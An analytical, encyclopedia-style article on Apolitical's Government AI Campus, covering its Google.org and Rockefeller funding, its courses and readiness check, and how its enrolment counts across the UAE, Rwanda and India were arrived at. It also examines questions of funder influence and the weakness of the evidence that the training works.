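# Apolitical's Government AI Campus: launch, design and uptake among public servants

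## Origins, goals and funding of the Campus

The Government AI Campus is a free online hub where public servants learn to use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). It has courses, events, a self-assessment tool and a forum where officials in different countries share experiences. "Public servant" here means anyone who works for a government body, from a ministry official to a nurse. Apolitical, a London company that runs a learning platform for government staff, launched the Campus in July 2023 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, and from Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google. Apolitical first planned to train 10,000 people and within a year raised the goal to one million. Nearly all the public information about the Campus comes from Apolitical, its funders or the governments that work with it, all of which have an interest in its success.

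### The company behind the Campus

Entrepreneurs Robyn Scott and Lisa Witter founded Apolitical in 2015, and its platform went online in June 2017, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research grants. Scott is the chief executive. The founders believed that officials around the world work on similar problems without knowing what others have tried, so a good policy often stays in one country or even one department. An EU grant for small businesses then helped pay for new features, including a community with paid subscriptions and a marketplace. Apolitical hoped to attract both officials and companies there, chiefly small technology firms with products to sell to governments.

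In March 2022 Apolitical raised £5 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. The investment firms Systemiq Capital and Perivoli Innovations led the round. Apolitical pitched it around climate, writing on its *News* page that both firms saw training governments as fundamental to climate action. Sifted, a news site on European startups, reported that any public servant could join the platform for free and that it made its money from its own short courses. The platform had 150,000 users by then. UKTN's *Apolitical CEO* (2024), a profile of Scott, reported that the company had raised £10 million in total and listed Google.org and Microsoft among the firms it worked with.

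Apolitical is a for-profit company, although press reports have sometimes described it as a not-for-profit. One such report, carried by the news-sharing service Nordot in June 2024, also referred to Robyn Scott as "he". In *Government is critical to solving global challenges*, Apolitical describes itself as "a for-profit company and a Certified B Corporation", a certification for businesses that meet certain social and environmental standards. Companies House's *Company Overview for APOLITICAL GROUP LIMITED (09812036)* lists a private limited company dating from 6 October 2015, and the same name appears in the copyright line of the platform's Apolitical help pages. The register entry alone does not show that Apolitical is for-profit, because a private limited company can also be run without profit as its aim. The confusion may come from the Apolitical Foundation, a separate non-profit that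 the company created and endowed with stock options. The foundation works on political leadership and runs programmes for people who want to stand for office, but it does not run the Campus.

### From ChatGPT to the launch

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Any official with a web browser could then use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, but most of their employers had no rules for it. By March 2023, 39% of the 289 people who answered an Apolitical poll said they were using such tools at work. *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), Apolitical's report on the first two years of the Campus, dates the first government guidance for staff to May 2023.

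Apolitical has given two different reasons for starting the Campus. In *Building AI capability in government*, a May 2024 guest post for the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), it wrote that most public servants use generative AI without any training, and that the Campus exists to close this gap. This is a safety argument, that people who already use the tools should learn to use them well. In its invitation to the launch event, *How public servants & policymakers can prepare for the age of AI* (2023), Apolitical worried instead that 55% of public servants were not using generative AI at all, and told them that AI was "not a fad". The two reasons are compatible, since a course can warn careless users and encourage reluctant ones. But a supplier of AI gains more directly from the encouragement, which is relevant to the Campus's funding.

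Scott hosted the online launch event on 6 July 2023. The speakers were Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of current AI; Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act; and the technology writer Azeem Azhar. Apolitical offered 10,000 free places. It named Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation as founding funders but did not state how much either gave. The first course followed in September.

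By June 2024 the pilot had, in Apolitical's words, "delivered training to 13,000 public servants", 30% more than the number of places offered at launch. Apolitical did not say whether these people had signed up for a course, finished one or attended an event, so the figure is best read as a count of participants. The company also said the pilot drew on content from Stanford Online, Stanford University's distance-learning arm, but its news page dates the launch of its first AI course with Stanford material to August 2024, after the pilot. Earlier events or lessons may have included some Stanford content, but Apolitical has not said whether they did.

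The July 2023 invitation and Apolitical's 2025 report both date the Campus to July 2023. However, when Apolitical (2026) announced in May that the Campus had trained 500,000 people, it wrote that the launch "in 12 languages" had taken place "less than a year ago". This probably refers to the twelve-language version, since the Campus had 11 languages in July 2025 and must have added the twelfth later, but Apolitical does not explain the wording. The announcement makes growth look about three times as fast as it was, because the Campus took nearly three years to reach 500,000 people.

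### The 2024 grant and the one-million goal

In June 2024 Google.org gave Apolitical $5 million to expand the Campus. The new aim was to reach one million government workers over the following two years, a hundred times the goal of the launch. The grant was to pay for:

- five new courses;
- meetings and briefings for senior decision-makers, and a series of articles by experts;
- new tools and frameworks to help government leaders with decisions about AI;
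- translation into ten languages, Arabic, Korean and Japanese among them;
- versions for particular countries, with local case studies and experts, in partnership with ministries.

The sum comes to $5 for each of the million. That budget is only workable for online material, where adding a learner costs almost nothing. It is also why Apolitical needed ministries as partners, since a government, unlike an advertisement, can bring in tens of thousands of staff at once.

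The wording of the goal has varied. Apolitical's headline on its news page described the grant as being "to train one million civil servants in AI", while the announcement itself gave the aim as to "reach" them. The difference is large, because Apolitical's later figures for reach include visitors to the Campus's web pages, and someone can visit a page without learning anything. The date has also moved. Two years from June 2024 would be June 2026, but by May 2026 the company was speaking of one million trained by the end of that year.

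The grant was large for Apolitical. It was worth roughly £4 million at the exchange rate of the time, nearly as much as the whole Series A. *Apolitical Group Limited*, a summary of the company's filings by the business-data firm Endole, shows 47 employees and £4.05 million in cash at the end of 2024, up £3.5 million from a year earlier. Endole does not break the cash down by source, and the company also won $2 million from the Bezos Earth Fund for climate training that September. Even so, the loss would be noticeable for a company of this size if Google.org did not renew its support.

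### Google's interest and Apolitical's independence

Google sells cloud computing and AI services to governments. Through Google.org, it also pays for training that encourages government staff to use AI. A course that makes officials more confident about AI makes them better sales prospects for every supplier, including Google, even if it never mentions a Google product.

Google has not clearly separated its giving from its business. Maggie Johnson, the head of Google.org, described its new focus on AI in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024) as an effort to "align it with what's important for the company". Doron Avni, Google's vice president of government affairs and public policy for emerging markets, spoke for the funder when Apolitical (2025) published its report on the first two years of the Campus. Johnson and Scott also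 presented the Campus together in Google's *Building Skilled Governments*, an interview on the company's public policy site. Apolitical datelined its May 2026 announcement from Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference in California.

The Campus is funded by one of several such grants. Dahut (2024), in *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce*, set out two for the United States: $10 million for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that was to open a centre for AI leadership in the federal government, and $5 million for InnovateUS, which trains state and local staff. Karen Dahut runs Google Public Sector, the part of Google that sells to American public bodies, and she announced the grants at its summit in Washington. The InnovateUS curriculum was to include access to Google's own training programme, Google Career Certificates.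 This grant is a useful comparison for the Campus because the funder's product is part of the teaching.

Google.org also funds projects as well as training. Its $30 million challenge, AI for Government Innovation, took applications from 19 February to 3 April 2026. Apolitical (2026) announced on 4 March that it was a strategic partner, and its specialists were to help Google's staff review the applications. Apolitical did not say whether Google.org pays it for this work. According to the FAQ for the *Google.org Impact Challenge*, applicants do not have to use Google products, but Google encourages them to consider several, including its Gemini Enterprise platform. Winners can receive up to $200,000 in Google Cloud credits. As far as possible, they must release what they build under an open licence, which limits how far a project can tie a government to one supplier. *MEET THE GOOGLE.ORG IMPACT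 CHALLENGE* lists the 15 projects Google.org chose, which range from disaster medicine in Japan to public transport data in Washington.

Apolitical receives money from Google.org for courses and helps it judge grants. In July 2026 it added Government AI Navigator, a database of public-sector AI projects, also with Google.org's support. Apolitical has its own commercial interest in promoting AI, because it sells training to government departments, and departments that feel behind on AI are more likely to buy it. In the 2025 report, Apolitical warned that governments that are not ready for AI will "miss a generational prosperity opportunity" and cited a consultancy's forecast of $1.75 trillion a year in productivity gains, an argument that also suits Google.

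Apolitical responds to the concern in a single sentence on the Campus's home page, stating that it develops and edits all Campus content independently, "without influence from our valued funders". Some details are consistent with this. Marcus was an odd choice of speaker if the aim was to advertise AI. The tools that Apolitical named as examples in the May 2024 guest post were ChatGPT and Perplexity, neither of which is Google's. The Rockefeller Foundation, the other founding funder, does not sell cloud services. These are small signs, though, and the statement covers only who writes the content. It does not address how the funding shaped the choice of subject, or whether a target of one million people pushed the company towards short introductory courses that governments can give to everyone.

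The claim is testable. Apolitical or Google.org could publish the grant agreement, which would show whether the funder sees drafts and whether payments depend on the number of people trained. Outsiders could count how often the courses mention Google's products compared with those of Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Purchasing records would be weaker evidence, because a government that makes AI training compulsory is probably keen on AI already and might have bought more of it from Google even without the Campus.

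The course on AI and procurement that Apolitical promised in its 2025 report may be the best place to look for the funder's influence. A careful official and a cloud company want roughly the same thing on most topics, but in procurement they are on opposite sides of a contract. A course free of that influence should teach officials how to compare suppliers, avoid dependence on one of them, and recognize when not to buy.

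## Courses, tools and community

Apolitical has since released the procurement course, *Smarter Procurement with AI*, which covers using AI in purchasing rather than buying AI. In Apolitical's outline, learners look for bottlenecks in public purchasing and work out where AI tools might help. One of the five learning outcomes deals with risks, including ethical and legal ones. None deals with comparing AI suppliers or avoiding dependence on one, though individual lessons may. The course is a poor test of Google's influence because it mostly leaves out buying AI, the subject on which Google and its government customers would disagree.

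Apolitical's catalogue, *Courses*, listed seven AI courses in August 2026, all free. Some of the company's other courses are labelled "premium", including one on quantum computing that Apolitical developed with Google's quantum team. Newcomers can go straight to a course, but Apolitical suggests starting with the self-assessment.

### The AI Readiness Check

Apolitical launched the AI Readiness Check in January 2025. It takes about six minutes, and participants begin by choosing one of three roles. Leaders set their organisation's goals for AI, oversee the work and find the resources. Implementers design and deliver AI projects. Users, such as a tax inspector who has tried a chatbot a few times, work with the tools. Each role has its own set of 20 yes-or-no questions.

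Judging by the results that Apolitical (2026) published in a January briefing, leaders who take its AI self-assessment answer largely for their organisation, such as whether it runs pilots, has a plan for buying AI systems or is getting its data ready. Implementers answer for themselves, for example on whether they know any framework for ethical AI. A "no" from a leader therefore points to a gap in the ministry, while one from an implementer points to a gap in their own training. According to Thian's article for the news site GovInsider, *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles*, the questions cover ethical use, innovation, applications in operations and decisions, and workforce readiness.

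Apolitical adapted the three roles from a 2023 framework for health workers in England, and drew the skills from lists by UNESCO, the Alan Turing Institute and the European Commission's research centre, as its *How ARC can help your work in government* explains. ("ARC" is the company's abbreviation for the Check.) The questions cover abilities from basic to advanced. Apolitical reported in July 2025 that the World Bank and the European Commission were reusing the Check's skill statements in a digital competency framework for Romania's civil servants.

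The yes-or-no format makes the Check quick but imprecise. Apolitical accepts that people will often feel "in the middle" and tells them to pick the nearer answer. Someone who has written two prompts and someone who writes them every day may both answer "yes", and neither has to demonstrate the skill. Apolitical also encourages people to retake the Check to follow their progress, so the "nearly 9,000 submissions" it counted by May 2026 may include more than one from the same person.

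At the end, the tax inspector gets recommendations based on the answers and access to a library of nearly 100 resources. The Check is anonymous. Participants must give their country, but job title and employer are optional. Apolitical may share the combined data with researchers and partners. These data would interest anyone selling AI or training to governments, including Apolitical, because they show where officials feel unprepared.

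### Three levels of course

The courses have three levels: awareness courses for people new to AI, practitioner courses for those who need more depth or work in a particular field, and leadership courses for senior officials. The levels resemble the roles in the Check but don't match them exactly. A minister, for example, can be a leader and still need an awareness course.

Four courses were available by July 2025:

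| Course | Level | Launch | Academic partner or reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government | Awareness | September 2023 | Reviewed by Keegan McBride, formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute |
| AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | Practitioner | August 2024 | Content from Stanford Online |
| AI Leadership in Government | Leadership | April 2025 | Designed with T. Alexander Puutio, an author on AI and leadership; reviewed by Leonardo Quattrucci of Sciences Po |
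| AI and the Future of Healthcare Systems | Practitioner | April 2025 | SDA Bocconi School of Management, Milan |

*Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government* is the flagship course, the one that some governments have made compulsory. It takes between 3 hours 35 minutes and 4 hours, by Apolitical's estimate. AI for Good's *Courses portfolio*, a catalogue on a site run by the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 3 hours 15 minutes for the French version. Learners work through short lessons at their own pace, in four sections that Apolitical describes in the introduction:

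1. a brief history of AI, common misconceptions and the main types;
2. risks, with case studies of harm to citizens, followed by problems that AI can help to solve;
3. ways to try AI tools securely and use them in one's own job;
4. preparation for a conversation about AI with colleagues.

The examples include Dubai Health's use of AI to detect diabetes. Learners earn a certificate of completion, but Apolitical's outline mentions no exam or pass mark. Without one, the certificate doesn't show that a learner understood the lessons.

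Apolitical gives no date for the course's last revision. The course page still describes the Campus as a programme for 10,000 policymakers, a goal the company replaced in June 2024. The lessons may be newer than the page, but their age matters because the first thing learners are supposed to take away is what AI can and cannot do, which has changed a great deal since September 2023. The introduction also assures them that AI is "not as scary or even as 'intelligent' as you first thought", a claim that was debatable in 2023 and is less accurate now. If Apolitical has not updated the lesson, government staff are earning an official certificate from a course that gives an outdated estimate of AI's abilities.

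*AI Fundamentals*, which AI for Good lists as a five-hour intermediate course, covers the technology in more depth. Its lecturers are Stanford faculty, instructors and fellows of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Learners study how AI works, what current regulations say and how these might change. They then examine uses in several sectors through "human-centred AI", an approach that starts from the effect on people. Apolitical lists analysing risks to trust, fairness and privacy among the course's outcomes.

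The healthcare course has the most sceptical outline of the seven. Apolitical wrote it to teach officials without a technical background "if and how AI is worth investing in", so a health official could finish the course and reasonably decide not to buy. Learners also assess how ready their own health system is for AI and set realistic timelines for adopting it. The leadership course, by contrast, assumes that adoption is the goal. According to AI for Good's *AI leadership in government*, senior officials learn how to prepare their staff and workplace culture for AI, so that people know enough about the technology, and feel secure enough, to experiment with it.

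In July 2025 Apolitical promised three more courses, on climate, core AI skills and procurement, and all three are now in the catalogue. The skills course became *Effective Prompt Engineering for Public Servants*, which covers how to write instructions for a chatbot and how to check and improve its output, with hands-on activities and quizzes. The climate course, *AI and Climate: Trade-offs and Transformation*, appears to be the one Apolitical planned to launch in Brazil in September 2025, with lectures from Stanford's school of sustainability.

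### Languages and the course assistant

By July 2025 the courses, sign-up and customer support were available in eleven languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. In May 2026 Apolitical gave the total as twelve but didn't name the new language. It may be Hindi, since Entarabi, an Arabic business site, lists a Hindi version of the Readiness Check.

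The Campus's eleven languages cover a large share of the world's officials, but not always those in its partner countries. Albania, Ethiopia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan were official partners in July 2025, but none of their main national languages was among the eleven. Partner governments may arrange their own translations, but without them local officials have to learn about an unfamiliar technology in a second language.

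Some learners can also use the AI Course Assistant, a generative AI tool that answers questions and recaps the main points of a lesson. Apolitical's 2025 report does not name the model it uses or give an accuracy rate for its answers.

### The action plan for leaders

Leaders who find gaps with the Check can turn to the AI Readiness Framework, the action plan it is based on. Apolitical published the plan in July 2024 in the report *Building the AI-Ready Government*. The plan takes governments from scattered pilots to routine use of AI in three stages, which Apolitical describes as getting the foundations in place, accelerating, and deploying AI across government at scale.

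Leaders following Apolitical's plan work in three areas. For strategy, they find out what AI can do for their government and plan how to achieve it. For people and skills, they pay for training, encourage experiments and set up groups in which staff learn from each other. For institutional governance, they define responsible use, manage risks and update the rules as the technology changes. Apolitical also puts "avoiding AI paralysis" under governance, a warning against too much control. It has trained teams in Scotland and South Africa to adapt the plan to their own circumstances.

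The plan has no stage at which a government decides that a use of AI is a bad idea and drops it. Scott, its chief promoter, knows the danger. In *You have to use the technology yourself*, an article for Civil Service World, she cited the Dutch welfare scandal, in which faulty automated decisions contributed to a huge failure in payments. She wrote that it "nearly brought down a government", but the Dutch cabinet did resign over it in January 2021.

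### The forum, events and the Government AI 100

Public servants can also join AI in Government, the Campus's online forum. It had just over 2,000 members in May 2024, according to an Apolitical guest post that LOTI published that month, and more than 7,000 in early 2025, according to Thian. Apolitical counted over 10,000 members from 127 countries in July 2025 and over 30,000 members in May 2026. Nearly a quarter of the members in 2025 were senior leaders and policymakers.

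These figures count members, not people who post. Apolitical's 2025 report reproduces two posts to show what the forum is like. In one, an official working on electronic courts in Ukraine asks for practical AI tools for handling typical cases and for spotting anomalies in how cases are assigned to judges. An international forum should be useful for this sort of question, but the post had only two comments. The other post had eight. Two posts are a tiny sample, but Apolitical chose them for a promotional report.

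The community forum is quiet, but Cameron King, who runs an employment programme for Kingston upon Thames council in London, said it led him to the AI networks of the Local Government Association and the Mayor of London. He compared searching for useful material to having to "kiss a few frogs".

The Campus had held more than 30 online and in-person events by July 2025, with over 9,000 attendees. They included sessions on prompt writing and ethics, as well as briefings for leaders, and partners included the Scottish Government and the World Bank. Speakers included Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, a book on why government technology fails, and Clare Martorana, a former chief information officer of the US federal government. Apolitical and Artha Global, a policy organisation, also held a roundtable alongside the AI Impact Summit 2026 with officials from Abu Dhabi, UNICEF and the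 World Bank.

Apolitical also publishes the Government AI 100, a list of public servants who lead on the adoption or regulation of AI. It first appeared in December 2024, and a new edition followed in January 2026. Apolitical had published 20 interviews with people on the list by July 2025. Officials can use the list to find people to learn from. It presumably also helps Apolitical get to know the people who decide whether a government takes up its courses.

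### The Government AI Navigator

In February 2026, Apolitical announced its newest tool, the Navigator database, and PolicyNova, an AI tool for the early stages of policy research, with $2 million from Google.org to build both (Apolitical, 2026). Navigator opened on 8 July with 300 projects from over 50 countries, according to Apolitical (2026), though GovInsider's *AI Navigator helps public officers find global government projects* put the number of countries at 40. PolicyNova was due later in the year, and Apolitical's news page had no launch notice for it by mid-August.

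Users can search projects by sector, country, type of technology or budget, see whether a project is a pilot or already in wide use, and ask the person who ran it questions. Public servants add their own projects using an AI form. Ula Rutkowska, Apolitical's head of research, told GovInsider that they can also publish failures, because failure builds more trust than a polished success story.

By August the Navigator had 366 projects. The first 30 in Apolitical's listing included a chatbot that speaks for Berlin's city trees and a system that phones patients in Chile to ask about their health. Eleven of the 30 came from Canada. None had any likes or comments, though the tool was only weeks old. None of the summaries described the project as a failure, although the full write-ups may include more about what went wrong.

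Some of the 30 are high-risk uses, such as Canadian systems that predict drug poisonings or mental health injuries among staff. Their one-sentence summaries do not mention error rates or safeguards. Another entry covers disaster damage in Kansas City, which worked with X, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Apolitical marks the Navigator's contents as "verified projects", but its *How to use the Government AI Navigator* does not explain who checks them or how. An official who wants to copy a project needs to know whether "verified" means that the project exists or that its claimed results are real.

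### Using AI and governing it

When the action plan came out, Scott said that leaders who are ready for AI are "better users, better buyers and better regulators". The Campus does much more to help public servants use AI than to help them buy or regulate it.

Apolitical lists 21 learning outcomes across five of the seven courses: the flagship, AI Fundamentals, healthcare, prompt engineering and procurement. Two are wholly about risks. Another five combine risks or responsible use with something else, such as weighing the opportunities and challenges of AI in healthcare. The other 14 are about how AI works or how to use it. This is a rough measure, since some outcomes may take much longer to cover than others, but the flagship course is divided similarly, with one section in four on risk.

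Most of the teaching on risk is also about careful use. Learners study how AI can harm citizens and how to check what a chatbot has written. Only the AI Fundamentals outline clearly covers regulation, and none of the 21 outcomes is about drafting rules, auditing a system or handling a citizen's appeal against an automated decision. The events have gone somewhat further, with sessions on AI regulation around the world and on protecting democracy. The healthcare course is useful to buyers, but only those who work in healthcare.

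For most public servants this balance is reasonable. A nurse or tax inspector needs to know what not to paste into a chatbot, but will never draft an AI law. The balance is harder to defend for senior officials, who decide whether a system is deployed and are accountable if it fails. Apolitical may be starting to fill this gap. On 11 August 2026 it announced a project with India's Capacity Building Commission, which oversees civil service training, to define good AI governance for officials and their institutions.

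## Enrolment counts and the governments behind them

By May 2026 Apolitical counted 500,000 public servants "trained" on the Campus, up from 13,000 at the end of the pilot two years earlier. About 300,000 of them appear to come from Rwanda, which made the flagship course compulsory, and India, which put it on a national training platform. Apolitical's totals do not all count the same thing, which makes the growth harder to measure.

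### From 100,000 to 500,000

In July 2025 Apolitical reported that the Campus had reached 100,000 public servants. According to a footnote, this includes all visitors to the site who used Campus tools or content. More than 62,000 people, from 125 countries, had enrolled in a course. Adding forum members, event attendees and completed Readiness Checks brings the total to about 85,000, even if nobody is counted twice. The other 15,000 or more presumably only read something on the site.

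Apolitical did not say how many of the 62,000 had finished a course, or whether the figure included staff in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had made the flagship course compulsory for over 54,000 people that spring. If all of them were included, only about 8,000 people in the rest of the world had enrolled in two years, fewer than the 13,000 Apolitical said it had trained in the pilot alone. Possible explanations include that many UAE staff had not yet enrolled, that Apolitical left out people who took the course on the UAE's own platform, and that some of the 13,000 attended events rather than courses.

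Apolitical announced the total of 500,000 people, from 163 countries, on 19 May 2026. The announcement described them as "trained", but the headline on Apolitical's news page was that they "are training", which could include people who never finish. Apolitical doesn't define either term, and it used "completed" only for Rwanda. The safest assumption is that the 500,000 at least started a course, and even that may be generous, since the 2025 total included visitors.

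Earlier that month, Apolitical had put its whole network at half a million people, including those who joined for other subjects such as climate. The two figures could describe the same people only if almost everyone in the network had taken AI training. More likely, the Campus total includes many learners from outside the network, who took the flagship course on a government platform. If Apolitical left these learners out in 2025 and included them in 2026, the change in counting accounts for a small part of the growth, at most about 54,000 people, the number of staff under the UAE's mandate.

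### Progress towards one million

The Campus was halfway to its goal by May 2026, a month before Apolitical's original two-year deadline. The new deadline is the end of 2026.

The Campus added about 40,000 people a month between July 2025 and May 2026, whether the starting figure is the 100,000 people reached or the 62,000 enrolled. It would have needed to add about 68,000 a month after that to reach its target on time. By early September Apolitical had not posted a newer total on its news page.

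A monthly average is a poor basis for a forecast, though, because one large government can add more people in a few months than the public website does in a year. Two or three more countries with as many learners as Rwanda would be enough to reach the goal, which looks difficult without them. Apolitical estimates that there are 200 million civil servants in the world, so even a million learners would be one in 200.

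### The UAE, Rwanda and India

Apolitical reports three large deployments, all of the flagship course:

| Country | Terms | Staff covered | Apolitical's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Compulsory | Over 54,000 federal staff | 50.5% of those enrolled had finished by June 2025 |
| Rwanda | Compulsory | The whole public service | Nearly 200,000 had finished by May 2026 |
| India | Available on a national platform | 31 million | 100,000 had taken it by May 2026 |

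According to Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory for more than 54,000*, federal staff take the course on Jahiz, the government's own training platform. Two months after the course opened there, the completion rate was 50.5%. Apolitical does not give the number enrolled, but if all 54,000 were, about 27,000 had finished by then.

For half to finish within two months is a lot compared with voluntary free online courses, which most people drop out of. It is less impressive for a compulsory course that takes about four hours. Apolitical does not give the deadline, so it is unclear whether the other half were late. A completion rate from a year later would be more useful, but in May 2026 Apolitical mentioned only that the UAE's Federal Authority for Government Human Resources had mandated the course. The story about the UAE appears under the name of Wafa Farhoud, a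 senior project manager in the Emirati government. In the only passage Apolitical quotes directly, Farhoud recommends the Campus but gives no numbers.

Rwanda's deployment is the largest. Its ministries for ICT and for public service made the course compulsory, and Apolitical reports that at least 76% of the people who completed it are frontline workers. That is about 150,000 people, or nearly one in three of everyone the Campus has trained. Apolitical does not define "frontline", which usually covers staff such as teachers, nurses and police officers. It also does not give the size of Rwanda's public service, which is needed to calculate a completion rate.

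A column in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, confirms the mandate but not the 200,000 completions. Carl Mabuka, co-founder of a Rwandan AI consultancy, writes that the ICT ministry has made AI training mandatory for all civil servants, whatever their role or technical background. He does not name Apolitical or its course, or say how many people have taken the training. He adds that, according to the ministry, the training needs only a few hours per week. The flagship course takes about four hours in total, so staff may have been spreading it out or taking other courses as well.

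Rwanda also has an agreement with the training provider ALX and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to teach up to 2,000 teachers and civil servants to use AI. That is a hundredth of the number Apolitical reports for the Campus, but the aim is more practical. Mabuka gives the examples of a teacher who uses AI to prepare better lessons and a nurse who uses it to look up the latest medical guidance.

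Language may have been an obstacle for some frontline staff. In July 2025, the Campus's eleven languages did not include Kinyarwanda, the first language of most Rwandans. Unless Apolitical has added it since or Rwanda made its own translation, these staff took the course in English or French.

India's Capacity Building Commission agreed in June 2025 to offer the flagship course on iGOT Karmayogi, the national training platform. Apolitical announced that this would bring the course to 31 million public servants. Eleven months later, 100,000 of them, about 0.3%, had taken it. Apolitical does not say how many finished.

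### Compulsory and voluntary training

If Apolitical's total of 500,000 includes all the learners in Rwanda and India, those two countries account for about 60% of it. If it also includes another 54,000 in the UAE, the share rises to about 70%. That would leave roughly 150,000 people in the other 160 countries, an average of fewer than 1,000 each.

The contrast between Rwanda and India shows how much a mandate matters. India has about a hundred times as many people as Rwanda, yet only half as many of its public servants have taken the course. Some of the gap must have other causes, since many of the 31 million in India have jobs that give them little reason to study AI, and the course competes with everything else on the platform. But Rwanda probably could not have reached 200,000 people without a mandate.

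The Indian result is also better than the 0.3% figure suggests. More people took the course there in eleven months than enrolled in all the Campus's courses worldwide in its first two years. Putting a course on a platform that officials already use, even as an option, seems to work much better than waiting for them to find Apolitical's website.

There is a good case for making the training compulsory. Volunteers are probably interested in AI already, and a mandate also reaches careless users who paste confidential records into chatbots and may see no need for a course. But it makes completion counts less informative. A volunteer who finishes has at least found the course worth four hours, while an employee who has to finish may just click through the lessons, and the course appears to have no exam that would reveal this.

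The totals therefore measure Apolitical's success with governments better than they measure demand among public servants. They also show little about uptake of the more advanced courses, because all three large deployments use the introductory course and Apolitical has not published enrolments by course. If few people go on to AI Fundamentals or the leadership course, most of the 500,000 have had no more than about half a day of training.

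Governments can also train staff on this scale without the Campus. Apolitical's 2025 report cites Singapore, which has enrolled more than 60% of its officers in a data and AI programme since 2019, and the UK, which planned to train 400,000 civil servants in 2025. It also mentions a Kenyan training centre that planned to reach 100,000 public servants in two years. Mabuka put the number trained there at just over 1,500, with 6,000 more planned. The Kenyan example is a good reason to treat any such programme's planned numbers, including the Campus's, as ambitions until someone has counted the people who finished.

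### Partnerships without published totals

Apolitical has many other official partners but has published few learner numbers for them. The arrangements differ mainly in who delivers the training.

In Brazil, the AI laboratory of the National School of Public Administration (ENAP) was working with Apolitical in July 2025 to adapt several Campus courses to the Brazilian public sector and translate them into Portuguese. ENAP planned to offer them on its online learning platform, which is open to the whole public sector. This resembles the Indian arrangement, but with more courses and more local content. The Indian result suggests that Brazil could also attract many people without making the courses mandatory, though probably a small share of those eligible.

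Ukraine chose a much smaller group. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation runs a training centre for chief digital transformation officers, who lead digital projects in public bodies across the country. In 2025 there were over 60 of these officers and 1,200 other "digital leaders". The centre uses the flagship course and the Readiness Check, and Apolitical gave its participants 200 free licences. Since the Campus is free, the licences presumably cover other parts of Apolitical's platform. Two hundred people are a tiny share of the 500,000 total, but they may have more influence over how Ukraine uses AI than thousands of people who take the course because they have to.

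Uzbekistan's Ministry of Digital Technologies planned training across government at all three course levels. Ethiopia's Federal Civil Service Commission has its own agreement with Apolitical. The company's news page dates the announcement to March 2024, but the year was probably 2025, because the announcement lists a vice president who didn't join until December 2024.

Apolitical works with the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises governments, in four countries:

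- Albania, with the national agency for the information society and the minister responsible for public administration;
- Indonesia, with the State Administration Institute;
- Ethiopia, with the country's AI Institute;
- Côte d'Ivoire, with the digital ministry.

The Ethiopian programme covers the awareness and practitioner levels, and the other programmes also include leadership courses. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, offers Campus training through its AI Skills Coalition.

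Google was more visible in Nigeria. Amonimo (2025), in *Google Partners With Nigeria to Train Civil Servants in AI Skills*, reported that Google launched the Campus there in October 2025 with the federal communications ministry. The launch in Abuja included a briefing for senior officials. According to Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian civil servants to receive AI training through Google and Apolitical partnership*, the programme was to train "thousands" of public servants. Adewolu Adene, who handles government affairs for Google in West Africa, told the audience that the real risk was missing the opportunity rather than AI itself, although the programme is partly about risks.

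Google is also a partner in an Africa-wide programme that began in September 2026. According to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026), a press release from the bank, the other partners are Apolitical and an AI centre that the UN Development Programme runs with Italy's industry ministry. The courses include AI Fundamentals, AI leadership and procurement. The programme is for officials who already work on AI in public services, digital infrastructure, partnerships with companies or innovation, and they apply online.

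The bank has not announced a target number. A programme with these entry conditions will probably add far fewer people than a national mandate, but those it adds will be able to use what they learn. Some may also negotiate with technology companies, including Google, which is providing the platform and content with Apolitical.

Apolitical has not announced a course or learner numbers for its August 2026 project on AI governance with India's Capacity Building Commission. The project is part of the Commission's Global Digital Capacity Building Alliance and is meant to draw on the practical experience of governments around the world.

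## Learner surveys and the effect of the training

Public servants who answer Apolitical's surveys rate the Campus highly, but nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of it, so the evidence that it works is mostly self-reported. The closest thing to a proper test is a small British trial of another Apolitical programme, in which officials who took the training reported better attitudes and behaviour than those who had not, but no higher productivity.

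### What learners report

In May 2026 Apolitical reported that 75% of public servants on the Campus were more confident in using AI, that 84% agreed the Campus had made them more effective at their job, and that 87% found the training relevant to their daily work. In Apolitical's July 2025 report, learners rated how likely they were to recommend the courses at an average of 8.6 out of 10. Events got 8.5 for value for time.

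These are good scores, and learners can judge well whether a course is relevant to their job. It is harder for them to judge whether it made them more effective. For example, someone who drafts letters faster with a chatbot may not notice mistakes in the letters.

The scores may also not represent everyone who took the training. Apolitical bases the 84% and the 87% on "more than 10,000 responses" each, about 2% of the 500,000 people it says it has trained, and does not say how many responses the 75% is based on. It does not say how many people it asked, so the response rate is unknown. If it surveyed people at the end of a course, it missed those who dropped out, who probably liked it less.

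Even if every learner had answered the surveys, the answers would not show whether the training caused any change. Apolitical has not published results from any test taken before and after a course, or any comparison with similar staff who did not take one. AI tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and many officials must have become more confident without any training.

### Confidence and use

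Apolitical also reports, based on more than 4,500 responses, that public servants who feel confident with AI use it more often and find more valuable uses for it. Scott called this a "strong correlation" and argued that more responsible use means better public services.

The correlation between confidence and use could exist even if the courses did nothing. People become confident by using a tool, so use may cause confidence rather than the other way round. An employer who provides a good chatbot and encourages staff to try it would increase both. To show that the training matters, Apolitical would have to compare trained staff with untrained staff who have similar jobs and the same tools.

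Using AI more does not always improve work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned who worked with generative AI. Generative AI improved both speed and quality on a task with documents. On a data task, the people using it produced work of 12% lower quality and were no faster. A course that made officials more confident about AI in general could therefore make some of their work worse.

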